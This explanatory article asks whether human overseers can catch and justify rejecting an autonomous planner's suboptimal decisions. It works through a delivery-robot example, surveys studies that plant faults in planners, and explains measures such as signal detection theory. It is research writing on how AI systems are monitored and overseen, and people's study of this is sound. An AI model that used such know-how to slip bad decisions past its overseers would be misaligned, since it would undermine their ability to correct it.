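# Can people detect and justify rejecting an autonomous system's bad decisions?

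## What does it mean for a decision to be suboptimal, and for a person to catch it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own course of action within a task someone has given it, such as a delivery robot, flight-planning software or a language-model agent that writes code. In many settings a person, the overseer, may accept the system's decision or override it, which means rejecting it and putting another in its place. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems, to deal with risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in their framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Since the 1990s, researchers have run experiments on whether people can tell a system's bad decisions from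 its good ones and say what is wrong with the bad ones. To run these experiments, they need a clear idea of what a bad decision is.

### How a planner chooses

Many autonomous systems are built around a planner, a program that chooses a sequence of actions by comparing the predicted consequences of the options. The planner scores each option with a utility function, which weights several concerns and combines them into one number. When the function adds up penalties, a lower score is better.

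*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) uses the example of an indoor robot that has to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of areas where people want privacy. In a simplified version with invented figures, the robot delivers a parcel by one of three routes, and its user assigns a cost of $1 to each minute, $10 to each collision and $2 to each private area crossed.

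| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Private areas | Cost to the user | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 + 8 + 6 = $24 | $7 |
| Middle | 12 | 0.6 | 1 | 12 + 6 + 2 = $20 | $3 |
| Detour | 15 | 0.2 | 0 | 15 + 2 + 0 = $17 | $0 |

Detour is the best route for this user. The last column gives each route's regret, which is how much worse it is than the best available route on the user's own scale.

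The figure of 0.8 collisions is an average over many deliveries. Suppose that each cluttered stretch of corridor has a 20% chance of one collision, independently of the others, and that Direct has four such stretches, Middle three and Detour one. Adding the chances along each route gives the expected numbers in the table.

Real planners seldom pick from a list of three. They have to settle what to do at each location, and an action may turn out in more than one way, so the output of many planners is a policy: a rule that says which action to take in each situation (at the lifts, turn left; in a cluttered corridor, halve the speed). Sukkerd and colleagues' planner uses a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of such problems. For each concern, the expected total from a situation *s* is

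J(s) = q(s) + Σ P(s′ | s) · J(s′)

where q(s) is what the policy's next action is expected to add (to the collisions, say), and P(s′ | s) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The planner multiplies the total for each concern by its weight, adds up the results and selects the policy with the lowest sum.

The weights matter a great deal, and their effect is hard to foresee. *Explaining Quality Attribute Tradeoffs in Automated Planning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot with two possible paths, one shorter but intrusive, the other longer and more obstructed but not intrusive. The planner takes the shorter path when all the weight is on travel time and the longer path when all the weight is on intrusiveness. It also takes the longer path when the weights are equal, and Wohlrab and colleagues ask whether that is really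 what the people concerned need. Their example has only five locations, but a realistic planning problem may have hundreds of thousands of states, too many for anyone to check the policy by reading it through.

### Whose preferences, which facts, which options

A decision is suboptimal if a better option is available, judged by the facts and by the preferences of the person the system serves. A change in the available options, the facts or the preferences can therefore change whether a decision is suboptimal. A user who cared only about time would be right to want Direct. If someone has locked a fire door on Detour, Middle is the best route the robot can take, and a user who rejects it in favour of Detour has rejected a good decision.

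A decision can be suboptimal because the planner has the facts wrong. Suppose the planner has the user's weights exactly right, but its map leaves out two of the three cluttered stretches on Middle. It then predicts 0.2 collisions there and a cost of $16, so it proposes Middle over Detour, which costs $17. The arithmetic is correct, but the decision is suboptimal because Middle actually costs $20.

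To settle whose preferences to use, Sukkerd and colleagues gave each participant in their experiment a list of dollar prices like the ones above. Participants had to say whether the robot's plan was the best available by those prices, so every question had a right answer. The drawback is that participants applied priorities they were given, whereas a robot's real owner has their own priorities and has probably never put a price on them.

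The overseer's decisions can be suboptimal too. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers may call a person's decision flawed only if a perfectly rational agent could have worked out the best response from the material the participant was given. The participant must therefore know the options, have information that bears on the uncertain facts, and know how the researchers will score the answer. Hullman and colleagues applied this standard to 46 studies of decisions made with AI assistance. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions, and only 10 of those 39 met the standard in at least one experimental condition.

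The planner and its overseer therefore need to be judged by different standards. Suppose the user's screen shows the false figure of 0.2 collisions for Middle, and she has no other clue. Accepting Middle is a wrong acceptance, since the decision was suboptimal, but it is also the best response to the information she had. An experiment should not count it as a lapse of judgement, because the error was in the map.

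### Crashes and bad luck

A robot that stalls in a doorway has visibly failed. A suboptimal plan is usually harder to notice because it can still deliver the parcel. This difference affects how well people cope. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015) reports an experiment in which participants controlled a simulated process with a decision aid. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then either disappeared or gave wrong advice without warning. Both failures made diagnosis less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Gaube and colleagues accordingly treat taking over from a failed system as the least demanding form of effective oversight, followed by detecting errors, and then by intervening on errors while leaving sound decisions alone.

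Conversely, bad luck can make the best decision look bad. Detour is the best route, but it has a 20% chance of a collision, in which case it costs $25. Middle avoids a collision on 51% of its runs and then costs $14, a dollar less than Detour without a collision. If two robots ran the two routes side by side, the one on Middle would finish cheaper about 59% of the time. Someone who judged the planner by the result of each delivery would therefore usually prefer Middle, the worse decision. Middle costs $3 more on average because collisions are more frequent there and each one is expensive.

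In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote that "A decision is therefore a bet", to be judged by the stakes and the odds. But they found that people also judge a decision by its outcome. They gave 20 undergraduates a set of medical cases and asked them to rate the decision itself on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The mean rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, though the physician had known the same things in both versions.

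Larger studies have replicated the result from the original sample of twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case in a pre-registered study with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings differed between outcomes by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original, where some students had remembered and repeated their earlier answers. The bias appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found it again in a US sample of 2,058. In this version, the stated risk was 2% in the case that ended in death and 8% in the case that ended well, which should have favoured the physician whose patient died. Participants still rated the successful decision higher, at 1.66 against 0.88.

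Baron and Hershey note that an observer who does not know what the decision maker knew may reasonably take a bad outcome as a hint of a bad decision. Outcomes can also help correct the estimated odds for future decisions. One collision on Detour is weak evidence against the figure of 0.2, but ten in ten deliveries would show that it is wrong.

The same difficulty arises when a language model learns from its own record. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), 11 models wrote a lesson from a run in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full reliability log and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time with that lesson in memory and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note instead. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Without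 that statement, a recent failure could reasonably suggest that something was currently broken, so Baron and Hershey's exception applies here too.

### From noticing to replacing

Now suppose the robot's map is correct, but it proposes Middle because nobody has changed its factory settings, which set the cost of a minute, a collision and a private area at $1 each. With those weights, Middle costs $13.60, Direct $13.80 and Detour $15.20. To catch this decision fully, the user has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault, give a reason that supports rejection and choose something better. She can succeed at any of the first three steps and still fail at the next.

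She may notice that something is wrong without being able to tell what. Today's route looks odd to her because the robot used to take the quiet corridor. But the incomplete map described earlier would have led to the same proposal, so she cannot tell from the route alone whether the weights or the facts are at fault. Gaube and colleagues draw a related distinction when they ask whether overseers have the relevant information, whether they detect the cue in it, and whether they interpret the cue correctly. Many experiments measure only whether people judge a decision to be good or bad. Sukkerd and colleagues' participants, for example, answered yes or no and rated their confidence, which shows whether they could recognise a bad plan but not whether they could have said what produced it.

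Or she may find the fault and still lack a good reason to reject the plan. She opens the settings, finds a collision priced at $1 instead of $10, and rejects the plan because "the collision price is wrong". She is right about the price, but a wrong price doesn't always produce a wrong route. If the setting had been $5 and the other two prices correct, the planner would have chosen Detour, the best plan, and the same complaint would have led her to reject it. A reason that supports rejection has to compare the plan with an alternative. Detour takes three minutes longer than Middle, which costs her $3, but it saves 0.4 expected collisions and one private area, which are worth $6 to her.

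Suppose she makes that argument, rejects Middle and presses a button marked "next best route". The planner still ranks routes by its factory weights, so it chooses Direct. Her override was well reasoned, but it raised the expected cost of the delivery from $20 to $24. In other cases, the overseer knows what to do but can't do it. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill, willingness and a workable intervention among the things she would need.

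*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) audits clinical AI systems that work through a case in stages. It intervenes at a system's first serious error and then scores what follows in three ways. The first score records whether the original error is gone by the next stage. The second records whether the error is gone and the new step is also clinically defensible and not potentially unsafe. The third records whether an unrelated, potentially unsafe problem appears within two stages. A correction can remove the original error and still fail on the other two scores.

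The later steps can also succeed without the earlier ones. *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005) examined how pilots deal with disturbances on highly automated flight decks. Overall, the pilots completed the simulated flight successfully, but they rarely diagnosed what had gone wrong, partly because of gaps in their knowledge of the automation and partly because they had no time. *Flight Deck Disturbance Management* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2007) describes a one-hour scenario, flown by 12 airline pilots, with three events chosen to provoke errors. In many cases the pilots fell back on generic and inefficient recovery methods. Such methods may be enough to land an aircraft safely, but they don't correct the fault. The same is true if the robot's user switches to Detour on a hunch. She saves $3 today, but tomorrow the factory settings will propose Middle again.

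## How do researchers make a planner decide badly on purpose?

To test whether people can find a fault, an experimenter has to know what the fault is, which is difficult when faults occur naturally. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), a team of expert AI researchers and developers examined a game-playing agent's reasoning and found real bugs, but the bugs did not always show in the action the agent chose. There is also no full list of natural bugs, so an experimenter cannot count the ones people miss.

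Researchers can instead take a working planner and introduce a known fault. They can give it the wrong weights, give it false information about the world, alter its finished plan, or give the overseer a fact that the planner lacks. The table shows how the first two faults change the delivery robot's scores.

| Route | Cost to the user | Robot's score, wrong weights | Robot's score, wrong prediction |
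|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $24 | $13.90 | $24 |
| Middle | $20 | $14.30 | $20 |
| Detour | $17 | $15.60 | $24 |
| Robot proposes | | Direct (regret $7) | Middle (regret $3) |

### Wrong weights

Suppose the experimenter sets the robot's prices at $1 a minute, $3 a collision and $0.50 a private area, while the user's own prices remain $1, $10 and $2. The robot now proposes Direct. Its screen accurately shows 10 minutes, 0.8 expected collisions and three private areas, and the user can apply her own prices to get a total of $24. The screen doesn't show the robot's prices. Unless it lists the other routes, it also doesn't show that one of them would cost her only $17. A total of $24 is neither good nor bad on its own, so without that list she has to find another route on the map and estimate its consequences before she has a reason to reject Direct.

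In their robot navigation study, Sukkerd and colleagues deliberately generated half of the plans from a randomly drawn objective that did not match the prices they had given the participant.

Researchers can change what a trial-and-error agent pursues by changing its reward, the number it learns to maximise. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) describes three agents that learned the arcade game Pacman from different rewards. One earned most for eating ghosts that had turned blue, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one earned a point for every step it survived. The paper argues that this method gives the agents different strategies, so participants have to work out what each agent is pursuing and can't simply look for an object it ignores. None of the three is defective, but an agent that is good at surviving may be a poor choice for someone who wants a high score. Outside the laboratory,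 a mismatch between what a system maximises and what its user wants usually takes this form too.

### Wrong predictions

The robot can also have the right prices but a map on which Detour takes 22 minutes instead of 15. It then scores Detour at $24 and proposes Middle. The screen shows true figures for Middle, but if it also shows the rejected route, it shows 22 minutes. A user who works out the cost of both routes will find Middle $4 cheaper, so the bad decision will look right to her. The list of alternatives would have exposed wrong weights, but here it makes the wrong prediction more convincing. To catch the error, she needs knowledge from outside the planner. She may have walked Detour herself, or the map may have a scale and 22 minutes looks too long for the distance.

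A false figure for a route the robot rejects can last indefinitely. The robot never takes Detour, so no delivery tests the figure. On the map with missing clutter, described earlier, the false figure was for Middle, the route the robot proposed, so enough collisions there would eventually have exposed it.

Researchers can also hide part of the environment from an agent. For *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent to play Space Invaders while masking the part of the screen that held its own ship. It needed 160 million game steps to become good enough, but it cleared every enemy in the video shown to participants. They also watched a normal agent and knew that one of the two had a sensor fault. Before seeing any explanation, 17 of the 30 people in one group picked the faulty agent. None of the group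 identified what it could not see, although the question named only four objects.

The out-of-date map can belong to the overseer instead. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, put 27 participants in charge of a robot in a mock search and rescue. The robot had the correct map and the participants had one that might be wrong, so the best available plan could look wasteful to them. This design tests whether people wrongly reject good plans. In the delivery example, the equivalent is a user who thinks that Detour takes 22 minutes and rejects it when the robot rightly proposes it.

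### Corrupted output

The experimenter can alter the plan after the planner has finished, without changing the weights or the facts. Suppose the robot will need to recharge after delivering the parcel. The experimenter replaces the plan's first step, "enter the north corridor", with "go to the charging dock", and the robot then continues along Detour four minutes late. The new step looks sensible because the robot does have to visit the dock at some point, but the delivery now costs $21 and the regret is $4.

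In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) used a restaurant game in which a player prepares several meals by a deadline with advice from a planner. To make the advice bad, they replaced the correct next action with one that a later meal would need. They wanted to avoid errors that anyone would spot, such as throwing a steak on the floor.

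Here the overseer can see the bad step but may not see how much time it adds. If the screen shows only the next action, she has to know the right order for the job to spot the fault. If it also shows total times, what she can detect depends on whether the experimenter recalculated them. Recalculated totals would show 19 minutes. The old totals would still show 15, and a careful reader could then catch the fault by noticing that the figures don't match the plan, without knowing which route was best.

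*UnifiedPlayers* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, uses five rules to corrupt records of correct work, and the rules differ in whether they leave an inconsistency to find. One rule changes a number in the agent's code, reruns it and replaces the recorded output, so the code and output still match. Another changes a step's programming-language label but keeps the old code and output, so the label no longer matches the code. The other three rules drop a reasoning step, swap two neighbouring steps, or cut the record short and attach a made-up answer, such as a number just above or below the right one.

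Corrupting the planner's output gives the experimenter precise control but is somewhat less realistic. No setting inside the robot explains why it would go to the dock first, so a participant who looks for the cause won't find one. The method is better at imitating a planner that searched poorly than one with the wrong priorities.

### Withheld information

In the last design, the planner decides well given its information, but the overseer has information it lacks. Suppose the user has an email saying that confidential interviews will occupy three areas along Detour today. Detour now costs her $23, so Middle, at $20, is the best route. The robot still proposes Detour, and the screen shows "private areas: 0". The user has enough information to reject the plan, but she has to remember the email and notice that it contradicts the zero on the screen.

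Military studies have favoured this method. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, made a drone-planning agent wrong by withholding information from it, such as the commander's intent. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had participants supervise a convoy while command told them by message which reported hazards were real. Each mission included 12 of these updates, mixed with messages for other units, and only two of the updates called for an override. The task is therefore partly a test of attention, but it also resembles real jobs in which a person stays in charge because they receive information that the software doesn't. Success shows that overseers can check a plan against their own knowledge, which is a different skill from finding an error in the information the planner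 used.

### Fixing the right answer

A planted fault doesn't always produce a bad decision, as the $5 collision price showed earlier. Software testers call a planted fault that changes nothing an equivalent mutant. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, notes that no general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, so it presumes equivalence when repeated trials show no significant difference. With a small planning problem, the experimenter can check directly by solving it once with the right settings and once with the wrong ones, then keeping only the cases where the second plan costs the user more.

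Near-ties are also a problem, because a participant who rejects the advice may have found an option that is just as good. Das and colleagues set the delivery times in their game so that only one plan would deliver every meal on time. *GANterfactual-RL* ran each Pacman agent for 50 games to establish which scored more and which survived longer, and left out one comparison because two of the agents survived for almost the same time.

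All of this requires a set of preferences to judge decisions against. Dollar prices specify preferences exactly, but they reduce the judgement to arithmetic. A description in words is more natural but less exact. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study that gives an idea of how much less. Twenty students read a short profile of a traveller's priorities and chose between two trip plans on the traveller's behalf. One plan met the traveller's original request. The other didn't, but it offered something else that the traveller valued or, in the decoys, something the profile listed as unimportant. Most participants agreed with the computed preference in 11 of 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. Only 76% of individual choices matched it, because participants disagreed with each other. An experiment that used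 such profiles and counted every mismatch as a failure of oversight could therefore report an error rate of about a quarter even if the planner worked correctly.

The experimenter can also use the participant's own preferences. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) derived weights from each participant's answers to preference questions, then compared plans built on those weights with arbitrary ones. This puts participants in a position closer to that of a robot's real owner. But the study had to rely on ratings, such as how accurate a plan seemed and how satisfied people were with it. When someone dislikes a plan that fits her stated preferences, she may have misjudged the plan, or the questions may not have captured what she wanted, and researchers can't tell which from ratings alone. Assigned preferences are therefore better for measuring whether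 people can detect a bad plan, although they are worse for predicting whether people would bother to look.

Researchers also need to control when participants learn a plan's outcome, because outcomes strongly influence how people judge decisions. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants who would be shown a plan's consequences had to accept or reject the plan before seeing them.

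### Checking that participants understood

A participant who accepts a bad plan may have misread the task. To guard against this, Sukkerd and colleagues asked participants for the total cost of each proposed plan and let them use a calculator. They also included an easy problem, in which the plan was either the only sensible option or a severely suboptimal one. They excluded 7 of 106 participants for unreasonable answers. Someone who passes these checks but still accepts a bad plan probably went wrong in comparing it with the alternatives, since they have shown they can work out its cost. Wright and colleagues required a score of 90% on their training tests, and the Pacman players had to answer every question correctly in a quiz on the rules.

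Screening limits the results to people who have just shown that they understand the scoring, which someone who owns a robot may not. It can also bias a comparison between groups. *GANterfactual-RL* recruited 30 people for each of three groups. After exclusions, the group without explanations still had 30, while the two groups with explanations had 28 and 23. One reason for exclusion was never looking at an explanation, which could apply only to the two groups that received them. The people left in those groups may have been more diligent, which could make explanations seem more useful than they are.

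### How often the planner is wrong, and whether people expect it

The share of bad decisions was half in the robot navigation study, three in eight in the drone study, one in three in the convoy study and about 15% in the restaurant game. Das and colleagues chose their figure because earlier work reported accuracies of 75% to 95% for systems of this kind. A high share gives researchers more data from each participant, but it also gives participants more reason to check the planner's decisions.

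Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much more. The model concerns a worker who checks AI drafts, but the reasoning carries over to plans. Suppose that a fraction q of drafts contain an error, that finding an error takes κ minutes on average, and that the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). An error that slips through costs c minutes later on, and one that the worker catches costs R minutes to repair. The worker who minimises total expected time then checks for

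V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

and doesn't check at all if q is below q†. Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which puts q† at about 0.85%. With those values the formula gives the following results.

| Share of drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 | 2% |
| 15% | 14.4 | 6% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 85% |

The same perfectly rational checker looks vigilant in the first row and negligent in the last. We therefore can't use an experiment in which half the plans are bad to estimate what fraction of bad plans people will miss in a job where one in a hundred is bad. Stakes matter too, and laboratory mistakes usually have minor consequences for the person who makes them. If c drops to 60 minutes, q† rises to 10%, and even at an error rate of 15% only two minutes of checking are worthwhile.

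In this model, how much a worker checks depends on what they believe the error rate is, so a warning can matter as much as the true rate. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate.

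Das and colleagues told their players that the adviser might make suboptimal suggestions and that identifying them was one of the goals. Chakraborti and colleagues gave a stronger warning through their scoring. Participants earned 50 points for a correct verdict and lost 20 for a wrong one, but would have lost 400 for approving a plan that the robot could not carry out, though no such plan appeared. Even when the robot's plan was the best one on their own map, participants spent five points on an explanation about a third of the time, which Chakraborti and colleagues attributed to the caution that the scoring encouraged. Studies with such warnings can test whether people detect faults when looking for them, but provide little evidence about whether people would notice faults without a warning. The convoy study was closer to working conditions in another respect, because participants had 15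 seconds to acknowledge each suggestion and also had to watch camera feeds for threats.

### How large and how visible the error is

People may notice regret of $7 on a $17 delivery more often than regret of $3, but a mistake's regret can differ from how visible it is. A route that loops past the same lift twice looks absurd and may cost only fifty cents extra, while Direct looks like the obvious way to go. For AI reviewers, at least, severity helps. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that almost every system tested detected, on average, more of the blatant errors planted in scientific papers than the subtle ones. Sukkerd and colleagues drew the planner's wrong weights at random, which lets both regret and visibility vary from one item to the next.

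A plain detection rate also weights all misses equally. Suppose ten plans are bad, nine with a regret of $0.50 and one with a regret of $7. An overseer who catches only the plan with the $7 regret has a detection rate of 10%, but if she replaces it with the best plan, she saves $7 of the $11.50 total regret.

The kind of error planted may matter as much as its size. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a range of AI systems review them. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors, roughly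 a quarter to a third of each. Litvak adds that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. Planted planner faults raise the same problem, since a detection rate holds only for the mix of faults the experimenter planted.

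## How is the ability to notice bad decisions measured?

Once researchers know which plans are bad, they can compare a reviewer's verdicts with the right answers. Suppose the reviewer looks at 100 plans, 15 of which are bad, with these results.

| | She rejects | She accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plan | 12 correct rejections | 3 wrong acceptances | 15 |
| Good plan | 17 wrong rejections | 68 correct acceptances | 85 |

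Suppose a reviewer checks 100 plans, of which 85 are good and 15 are bad. She wrongly accepts 3 bad plans and wrongly rejects 17 good ones, so her accuracy is 80%. Someone who accepted every plan without reading it would score 85%. But if each wrong acceptance costs $100 and each wrong rejection costs $10, her mistakes cost $470, while accepting everything costs $1,500. Accuracy ranks her lower even though her mistakes cost less, because it counts all mistakes equally and most of the plans are good.

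Accuracy is still the most common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 16 of them used accuracy. But a total score can rise even if people get no better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

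Counting only the bad plans that people catch has the opposite flaw, since someone who rejected every plan would catch all 15. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives a parallel example from memory research. If a person sees 25 faces from an earlier list and says "yes, I saw that one" to every face, they may have a perfect memory or none at all. Only a test that also includes new faces would show which. Wixted calls the failure to include both kinds of item "surprisingly common".

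### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the 1950s, separates how well people tell bad plans from good ones from how readily they reject plans in general. It assumes that each plan arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer, who rejects any plan that arouses more than a threshold amount. Bad plans arouse more suspicion on average, but a good route that looks wasteful can arouse more than a bad one that looks obvious. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad plans. Researchers can then calculate how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies from the proportions of bad and good plans that the overseer rejects.

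Let H be the share of bad plans that the overseer rejects and F the share of good plans that she rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, and response bias, c, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The reviewer rejected 12 of 15 bad plans and 17 of 85 good ones, so H is 0.8 and F is 0.2. Since z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84, her d′ is about 1.68 and her c is 0. The average bad plan therefore looks about 1.68 standard deviations more suspicious to her than the average good plan, and her threshold is halfway between the two. c is negative for people who lean towards rejecting plans and positive for people who lean towards accepting them. Anyone who rejects good and bad plans at the same rate has a d′ of zero.

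Textbooks call H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. They call a correct "no" a "correct rejection", which here would mean accepting a good plan.

### Where the threshold should be

The next table compares our reviewer with two others who have the same d′ of 1.68 but different thresholds. The figures are averages for 100 plans, 15 of which are bad.

| Reviewer | c | Bad plans caught | Good plans rejected | Accuracy | Cost of mistakes |
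|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.50 | 63% | 9% | 87% | $626 |
| Balanced | 0 | 80% | 20% | 80% | $470 |
| Strict | −0.34 | 88% | 31% | 72% | $440 |

The strict reviewer has the lowest accuracy and the cheapest mistakes. Her threshold is in fact the best one for a person with this sensitivity. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies signal detection theory to people who work with decision aids, and uses the standard result that the best threshold depends on the payoffs. For these plans, the overseer should reject whenever what she sees is at least β times as likely to come from a bad plan as from a good one, where

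β = (share of good plans / share of bad plans) × (cost of a wrong rejection / cost of a wrong acceptance)

This gives a β of (85/15) × (10/100), or about 0.57, and the matching c is ln β / d′, or −0.34. An overseer may therefore be right to use a criterion that rejects almost a third of good plans.

If only one plan in 100 were bad, β would rise to 9.9. At the best threshold, the same reviewer would then catch only 30% of the bad plans and reject slightly more than 1% of the good ones. Unlike in Lijo's model, this happens even when checking takes no time, because almost every alarm would be false. Comparing d′ between a laboratory and a workplace is therefore safer than comparing H, but only if people look equally hard in both places.

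The threshold for rejecting work can also move when the quality of the work stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers caught nearly all planted errors, however detailed the accounts of how the work was done. But as those accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct answers that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

If a score adds up the consequences of each decision, many small successes can offset one disaster. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, design tests of how well people work with AI. They apply signal detection theory to checking tasks, but they cap the score after a serious failure so that a candidate can't make up for it elsewhere.

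### How many bad plans a study needs

A participant who catches every bad plan has an H of 1, which makes z(H) infinite. Wixted describes a standard correction, which replaces 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of bad plans. With this correction, someone who rejects every bad plan and 20% of good plans has a d′ of 2.68 if there were 15 bad plans, but only 1.99 if there were four. Part of the difference in d′ between two participants, or two studies, can therefore come from the number of bad plans shown.

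Small samples make estimates of d′ imprecise, even without perfect scores. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for our reviewer's d′ runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, and most of that uncertainty comes from having only 15 bad plans. Sukkerd and colleagues had each participant judge three main scenarios, far too few to measure individual sensitivity. They instead analysed 297 answers from 99 people together, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between questions.

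The assumption of two bell curves of equal width can also fail. Researchers can avoid it by asking people how confident they are in each verdict and plotting H against F at every level of confidence. The area under this curve, called the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad plan looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. For our reviewer, it is 88% if the bell-curve model holds. Researchers can also show people two plans side by side and ask which is worse. This removes the threshold, and Wixted considers plain percentage correct a fine measure for such tests. But a robot usually proposes one plan at a time, and its owner has to decide how much suspicion is enough to reject the plan.

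### Equal accuracy with different thresholds

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection theory to compare ways of presenting AI assistance. They recruited 320 people in the UK and analysed data from 290. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in each set of 16 words, with 10 training trials that gave feedback and 10 test trials that did not. A control group had no AI. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation, one with no additional support, one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group used a design called hypothesis-driven, in which they could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

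Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold (c) did. Compared with the control group, c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with an explanation added and 0.21 lower with the exploration tools. People who received recommendations therefore needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. In the hypothesis-driven group, c was 0.09 lower, which was not significant. Participants with more task knowledge had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different.

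The experiment shows that two interfaces can produce similar accuracy with a different mix of errors. It provides less evidence about oversight, because a hit meant finding a theme that was there, not rejecting a wrong recommendation. To measure oversight, researchers would have to sort the trials by whether the AI was right. The contrast between the recommendation-only and hypothesis-driven designs is also fairly weak, since their thresholds differed by only 0.10.

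Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and advocate designs that keep people's thresholds stable. But the control group's c was 1.16, a strong lean towards answering "no". If themes were present in half the trials and both kinds of error were equally serious, the best c would be zero, and the recommendations would have moved people towards it.

### What people would have done without the advice

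Studies of planners often report the two rates separately. In their restaurant game, Das and colleagues measured suboptimal action avoidance, the percentage of bad suggestions that players did not follow, and optimal action conformance, the percentage of good suggestions that they did follow. These correspond to H and 1 − F. Conformance was similarly high in the three groups that received corrupted advice, but avoidance differed. An overall accuracy score would have made that difference look smaller, because about 85% of the suggestions were good.

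However, a player can avoid a bad suggestion without noticing that it is bad. She may have been about to chop the lettuce anyway and paid no attention to the advice. She may also reject a bad suggestion and do something worse, which still counts as avoidance. To check whether the players' own choices were any good, Das and colleagues also added up how late the meals were.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with the problem of coincidence by asking people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two ratios:

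Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people changed to match correct advice / all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

Relative self-reliance = correct first answers that people kept despite wrong advice / all correct first answers followed by wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can change independently. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with 200 participants found that explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

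Either ratio can mislead on its own. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 judgments from 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When people's first answer was right and the AI disagreed, they rejected its advice 80% of the time, which looks like good error detection. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they still rejected its advice 66% of the time. Treating these pooled rates as H and F gives a d′ of only about 0.4, so the apparent skill at resisting wrong advice was mostly a habit of sticking with the first answer.

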